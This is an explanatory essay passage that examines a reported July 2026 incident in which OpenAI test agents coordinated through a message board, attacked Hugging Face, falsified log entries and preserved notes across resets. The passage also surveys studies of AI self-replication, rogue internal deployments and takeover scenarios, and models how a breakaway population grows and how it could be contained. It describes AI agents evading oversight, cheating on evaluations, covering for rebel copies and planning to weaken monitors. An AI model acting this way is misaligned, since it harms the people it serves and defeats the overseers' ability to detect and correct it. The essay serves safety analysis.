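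That makes OpenAI's slow discovery harder to excuse. It had records of the agents' reasoning, in which they openly discussed what they were doing, but its alerts did not lead it to the board's role in the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The centre in this case was a company staffed by people, and it could have detected the defection from evidence it already held.

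### The sudden stop on 12 July

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, and activity on the board fell sharply. The agents that stopped included all 11 that an AI analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack.

METR does not know what stopped the agents. The investigators think some outside process probably ended the runs, because the agents came from at least two batches with different starting times, and the investigators did not see them discussing many budgets running out at once. There is no sign that OpenAI was trying to halt the attack, which it had not yet noticed.

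It is unclear whether the organisation collapsed because it lost its coordinators. It lost a large share of its ordinary members in the same minute, and the agents already had a reason to lose interest because the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer. On 13 July Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. A test of how much the coordinators mattered would stop only them and leave the rest running.

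The surviving agents were briefly without a leader, but by the morning of 13 July the agent that introduced signatures was directing others. After that date, another set of agents found the board and copied the practice of signing from the messages there. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain high-level access to OpenAI's systems.

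Before the attack, an attempt to clear the board had failed for a different reason. Agents were already using an earlier message board in the same software store. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the store with a fresh one, which erased their messages, but two days later new agents had built another board. The models still tended to build boards, so erasing the notes did not help. Stopping many of the agents was not enough either, since the notes survived.

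Individual resets had a similar weakness. A reset returned an agent's memory to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. At least one agent found messages there that it didn't remember sending. Others backed up their notes on the board so they could resume work after a reset. A government that resets its copies every Sunday would have to control every place where a copy can leave a note, including places nobody designed for notes.

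### Where the habit came from

Some of the copies' behaviour dated from before July. OpenAI says it trained the internal model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. In normal use, such a model can start a few subagents and exchange messages with them through an official tool. The ExploitGym agents had no such tool, but some agents had already learned during training to improvise.

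In one training task in May, an agent that lacked a file guessed that another agent might have it and left a note in the software store asking for it. Other agents found such notes, added their own and used the replies. In rare cases training then rewarded the behaviour. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly level, but the rate of more serious cases, such as passing on data that agents weren't meant to share, had risen sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit came from training with the official tool, where working with other agents helps.

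The model's readiness to accept assignments may have the same origin. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training agents to collaborate could explain why they treated requests on the board as instructions, but the inquiry did not cover that question. If the researcher is right, the incident is better evidence of the effects of this model's training than of how copies behave naturally. However, agents that companies use in fleets get much the same training, because they need to accept assignments from other agents.

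This incident was closer to a shared failure than to divergence. Hundreds of copies with the same trained tendencies, given similar impossible tasks, went against their developer in the same direction within days. Resetting any one of them to its saved state would not have removed the tendency, because the saved state already had it. Using a different model would not have fully prevented the problem either, since instances of GPT-5.6 Sol joined in. Nobody can tell from the published figures whether those instances were less likely to join, because that depends on how many of them OpenAI launched.

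OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June staff investigating an alert linked it to ExploitGym agents exchanging messages through the software store, and the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several such signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not grasp at the time how important the messages between agents were.

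OpenAI now monitors its models' reasoning more widely, and it claims that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that the models' tendency to attack outside systems during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions it uses for customers. OpenAI produced both findings itself, after it knew what to look for. The second still suggests that the agents' conduct depended heavily on their instructions as well as their weights.

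### What the investigators could see

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Many of these were millions of tokens long, so the investigators left most of the reading to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation.

These AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR warns that they may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was, and it could not rule out that the analysts lied. The figures on assignments and motives come from their analysis, so they are less reliable than the counts of agents and messages. A centre that used its own copies to investigate a revolt by other copies would have the same problem.

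The records covered nearly all the messages on the board. When the investigators picked 100 messages at random, the AI analysts traced 99 to an agent in the collection. However, parts of many records were missing, and about 7% of all the records contained entries that agents had falsified. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to find.

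OpenAI set the scope and could remove any non-public information. It limited direct quotation from the agents' reasoning to 30 passages, so much of the evidence about motives is paraphrased. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. One of the noted removals concerns how the internal model was trained and used, which would be the most useful information for judging whether training produced the hierarchy.

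The collection also consisted almost entirely of agents that had used the board. Tens of thousands of others ran in the same tests, and the published reports don't show how many of them found the board and ignored it. The 90% who joined the attack were therefore drawn from agents already taking part in unauthorised cooperation, so the figure doesn't measure the chance that a typical copy will rebel.

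The investigators also could not run the model again, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and locked its weights away. They therefore could not test whether the same copies would have organised themselves if their tasks had been solvable, or if the "exact duplicate" had never arrived.

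## What a copy that breaks away could do, and what would stop it

The agents on OpenAI's message board did things the company had not authorised, but they ran on its machines, in test runs it could end. A true breakaway copy would keep running after its owner tried to stop it. The danger depends largely on how many other copies leave with it.

### Who could still respond

Suppose only the inland copy stops following the centre. The centre, the other copies and the people who run the machines can still let its authority expire, shut down its computer and start a fresh copy. The breakaway copy might do great harm first, for example by opening a dam, but the rest of the government would still work.

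If a regional copy takes its subordinates with it, as An Lushan took his officers, nobody in the regional administration is left to object. The centre and the other regions can respond only from outside, and they may first have to find out whether the region has rebelled or its cables have failed. They also have to be careful, because the rebel copies run the region's pumps and hospitals, and cutting off the electricity to stop the copies would also stop the pumps.

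In the worst case, the whole line of copies turns against the people it serves, perhaps because of a fault in the shared weights. The centre is a copy too, so it can't be trusted to reset the others. Only people with physical access to the machines, AI systems from a different lineage, and devices that don't take orders from the copies could respond. In July 2026, outsiders could still respond. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Under a planetary AI, the copies at fault might run both the company and the police.

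Those copies could do damage from the posts they already held, without escaping or multiplying. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* sorts possible disasters by whether they involve a "rogue deployment", which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. A revolt by all the copies might therefore not involve a rogue deployment.

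A smaller group of copies would need somewhere to keep running. AI agents have already broken into other people's systems and out of their own test environments. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes these incidents from full escape and from infiltrating an organisation from inside, both of which he calls hypothetical but perhaps near.

### What a breakaway copy needs

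The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divides breaking away into four tasks. The copy has to obtain resources such as money, get hold of the model's weights, start running on another computer, and stay there for a long time.

A copy that governed a province would already control a budget and perhaps several data centres, whereas today's models would have to buy or steal access to data centres. But if the centre controlled nearly all the world's large computers, the copy would have few places to run undetected.

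Some breakaway agents might not have the weights. *Personality self-replicators*, a LessWrong post, considers agents that spread their character while running on a company's model. The company could cut them off if it could tell their requests from those of ordinary customers.

### Tests of the separate skills

The UK AI Security Institute has tested models on simplified versions of these tasks since 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of them. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. They did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and worse at starting a copy on another machine and keeping it there.

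At the time, the institute thought models were unlikely to replicate themselves under real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without being noticed. If a copy had a 60% chance of completing each of four steps and could try each only once, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. It could often try again, but each failure might reveal it.

According to the UK AI Security Institute, a model that fails any of these tests probably can't replicate itself, but one that passes them all might still fail to combine the component tasks. The institute also found no evidence of models trying to replicate themselves spontaneously.

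*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. It rates the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative" because the only two studies on it pointed in opposite directions. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely autonomous replication is. The paper also notes that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically, because a fully realistic test of escape could let the model escape.

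### Demonstrations in 2026

Newer models have since carried out the whole process in laboratories. In May 2026 Palisade Research published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). Claude Opus models succeeded more than 80% of the time in some scenarios, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Euronews (2026) adds that the target systems were deliberately vulnerable and that real networks are often better protected. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who has built AI systems, told Live Science that the result was "more a worm with a planner attached". (A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another.)

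Palisade's paper distinguishes AI that people release on purpose from AI that replicates on its own initiative. Its experiment is better evidence about the first kind, because the researchers wanted the model to spread. Even the first kind would be a problem for a government by copies, because an enemy who stole one copy and gave it new instructions could start a breakaway population even if every official copy stayed loyal.

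*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a second experiment, run on an isolated network, in which single attempts often failed but the remaining copies could keep trying. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and 50 copies tried independently, at least one would succeed about 92% of the time. However, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which would reduce the advantage of numbers and help the defender.

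Zhou and Freeman warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026) that small models might be only months from replicating themselves across cheap household devices. In their work for Anthropic, they found that models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them, while stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. The copies might take days to double in number, but no central switch would turn them off.

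Critics quoted in the Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate* objected that models are too big to move efficiently and could not find enough computing power. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration" in the warning. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said nobody yet knew how likely self-replication was. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports a more specific objection, that the experiments did not show true self-replication because the controlling model ran elsewhere.

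The objection about size applies strongly to copies of a governing AI. At four bits per weight, a model with 30 billion weights takes up 15 gigabytes, while the trillion-weight model in the earlier example takes up 500. The larger model could not run on a household device, and far fewer machines could hold it. A breakaway copy would therefore have to choose between large computers, which are easier for the centre to watch, and small ones, which could run only a much weaker model. That weaker model would be a different AI, and the copy would itself have trouble keeping it loyal.

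### Rogue deployments inside companies

A breakaway copy might do better to stay where the large computers are. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined this possibility at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the companies' most capable internal models and unpublished information. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make those deployments highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected this to change substantially within months.

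The motive the METR report describes is a wish to appear successful, not a wish for freedom. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes its finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". An agent that wants to appear successful may find that more computing power or less supervision would help. The report also documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. These incidents show that such behaviour occurs at several companies, but not how often, because nobody knows how many cases went unnoticed.

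METR acknowledges that a company could withdraw from the exercise at any point without the public knowing, and could have its unpublished information removed or made anonymous. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Its conclusion concerns what was plausible in February and March 2026, and METR did not report finding a rogue deployment that had established itself.

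Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the July incident, gave a more alarming personal assessment in August. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expected that agents would probably be able to set up a covert, lasting deployment inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027.

She was not predicting a takeover by that date. In her scenario, the hidden agents would first weaken the systems meant to find them, then try to make newer models loyal to the group. Meanwhile, the company would hand over more of its work to AI, until the group effectively controlled the company and the development of later models. If governments and armies had also come to depend on those models by then, the group might be able to seize power.

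One objection is that "halfway" has no clear meaning when nobody knows how hard the remaining steps are. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, and Hugging Face shut out the last of them within days. Surviving for months while a company searches for them could be much harder than anything they did. The agents were also trying to pass a test, which gives them no obvious reason to keep a secret organisation going after the test ends.

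Cotra can reply that the agents did pursue projects that outlasted individual runs, and gave up some of their own chances in order to help the group. They also studied how to alter records. If they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of an automatic scorer, they might have left much less evidence.

Cotra's claim about the first step is better supported than her claim about the last. METR had already judged small deployments plausible, though she works there, so the assessments aren't independent. The later steps require companies and governments to keep handing over power without noticing what has happened. Better isolation of test machines, or a change in training, could interrupt the process before then.

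### Copying against removal

Once some copies have broken away, their number depends on how fast they multiply and how fast somebody removes them. If each copy takes *D* days on average to produce another generation's worth of copies (the doubling time), and removal alone would halve the population every *H* days, then the number after *t* days is

N(*t*) = N(0) × 2^(*t*/*D* − *t*/*H*)

The table starts with 1,000 breakaway copies that double every 10 days.

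| Half-life under removal | What happens to the population | Copies after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | Halves every 10 days | About 16 |
| 10 days | Stays level | 1,000 |
| 20 days | Doubles every 20 days | 8,000 |
| No removal | Doubles every 10 days | 64,000 |

The same copies can therefore die out or spread, depending on the defence. Delay also matters. One copy that nobody notices for 100 days becomes about 1,000. Even if the centre then removes copies at a rate equivalent to a 5-day half-life, it needs roughly another 100 days to get back to one.

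When there are only a few copies, chance often decides whether they survive. In the row with a 20-day half-life, the removal rate is half the copying rate. If copies multiply and disappear at random at those rates, a population that starts from a single copy has a 50% chance of dying out. If ten single copies escape separately, the chance that all ten populations die out is less than one in a thousand. A government that has seen several breakaways fail therefore can't assume that the next one will fail too.

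Differences between hiding places can also mislead the defenders. Suppose removal alone would halve 900 of the 1,000 copies every 5 days, but the other 100 are better hidden and would take 20 days to halve. If new copies stay in the same kind of place as their parents, the total falls to about 390 after four weeks, and the centre might think it is winning. But most of the remaining copies are then the better-hidden ones, and the total passes 1,000 again after about 66 days. Cancers that return after treatment often do so for a similar reason.

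### When numbers make copies more capable

The formula assumes that a copy multiplies equally well alone or in a crowd. Crawley and Tanaka drop that assumption in their model, in *Ecology of AI Agents* (October 2026). Some animals survive better in groups, as goldfish did in a 1932 experiment. If the benefit is large enough, a small population of a species shrinks while a large one grows, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect.

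In the model, *N* copies work together on each attempt to add more copies, and the attempt succeeds with probability *p*(*N*). Success adds κ new copies per existing copy. Over the same period, the population loses a share μ of its existing copies. It grows if κ*p*(*N*) is greater than μ, so *p*(*N*) has to exceed μ/κ. If μ is at least as large as κ, the population can't grow even if every attempt succeeds.

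Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of failure falls as the group grows, in proportion to *N*^(−β), where β measures how much the copies gain from working together. In their example, 16 copies have a 10% chance of success but need 20% to keep their population from shrinking. With β = 0.035, they reach 20% at about 463 copies. A company that tested 16 copies would see the population shrink and might wrongly infer that a population of 1,000 would shrink too.

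Because of this threshold, defenders don't have to find every copy. If they can push the population below 463, it should then decline without further effort. They could also cut the links between copies. In the same example, 1,000 copies working together would grow in number, but if they were split into ten groups of 100 that couldn't communicate, each group would shrink.

The threshold is very uncertain because it depends strongly on β. Doubling β would lower it to about 86, and halving β would raise it to about 13,400. Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that any current population is near a threshold. They note that OpenAI's published results for teams of agents on cybersecurity-related tasks go up to only 16 agents, although OpenAI has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematical problem. Their model leaves out the possibility that large populations are easier to detect, and it stops applying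 when the copies run short of computers.

### Whether the centre could contain them

A centre that already ruled the planet would have a huge advantage. If 1,000 of its 10 million copies broke away, the rest would outnumber them by about 10,000 to one. The centre would also control most of the chips, cables and power stations. It could try to predict what the breakaway copies would do by giving fresh copies what it knew of their contexts and watching how they acted.

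It would also help if the developer searched its own records. After four incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that its models had reached the internet. An automatic first stage selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. A developer can evidently check its agents' work at this scale, but such a search covers only runs that left a record, and here the reviewer came from the same family of models as the agents it was checking.

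The rebels would have the advantage of knowing how the centre inspects its copies, what it counts as suspicious and how it usually responds. They could also predict the loyal copies' reasoning by considering what they would have done before the break. Both advantages would be greatest at first, because the centre could then change its procedures.

A shared fault would be more serious, because whatever argument or situation led the first copy to rebel might also turn the copies sent to stop it. Suppose that whenever a loyal copy finds a rebel, it either shuts the rebel down or joins it. If 10% join, 100 encounters remove 90 rebels and create 10, leaving 80 fewer. If half join, the number of rebels stays the same. If 60% join, every 100 encounters add 20 rebels, and sending more searchers makes the revolt grow faster.

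Nobody has measured what percentage of copies a rebel could persuade, and an average could be misleading because copies of the same model might nearly all resist one argument and nearly all give in to another. The peer-preservation tests suggest a milder problem, in which a copy searching for the rebel finds it and reports that it found nothing, without joining it.

The centre could reduce the risk by using searchers from a different lineage and keeping them from reading the rebels' messages. It could also rely more on controls that require no judgement, such as a dam that rejects expired orders or a power switch operated by people. These would still work if the whole line turned, provided they were already in place and the copies could not disable them. To protect against its own failure, the centre would have to let somebody else keep the power to shut it down.
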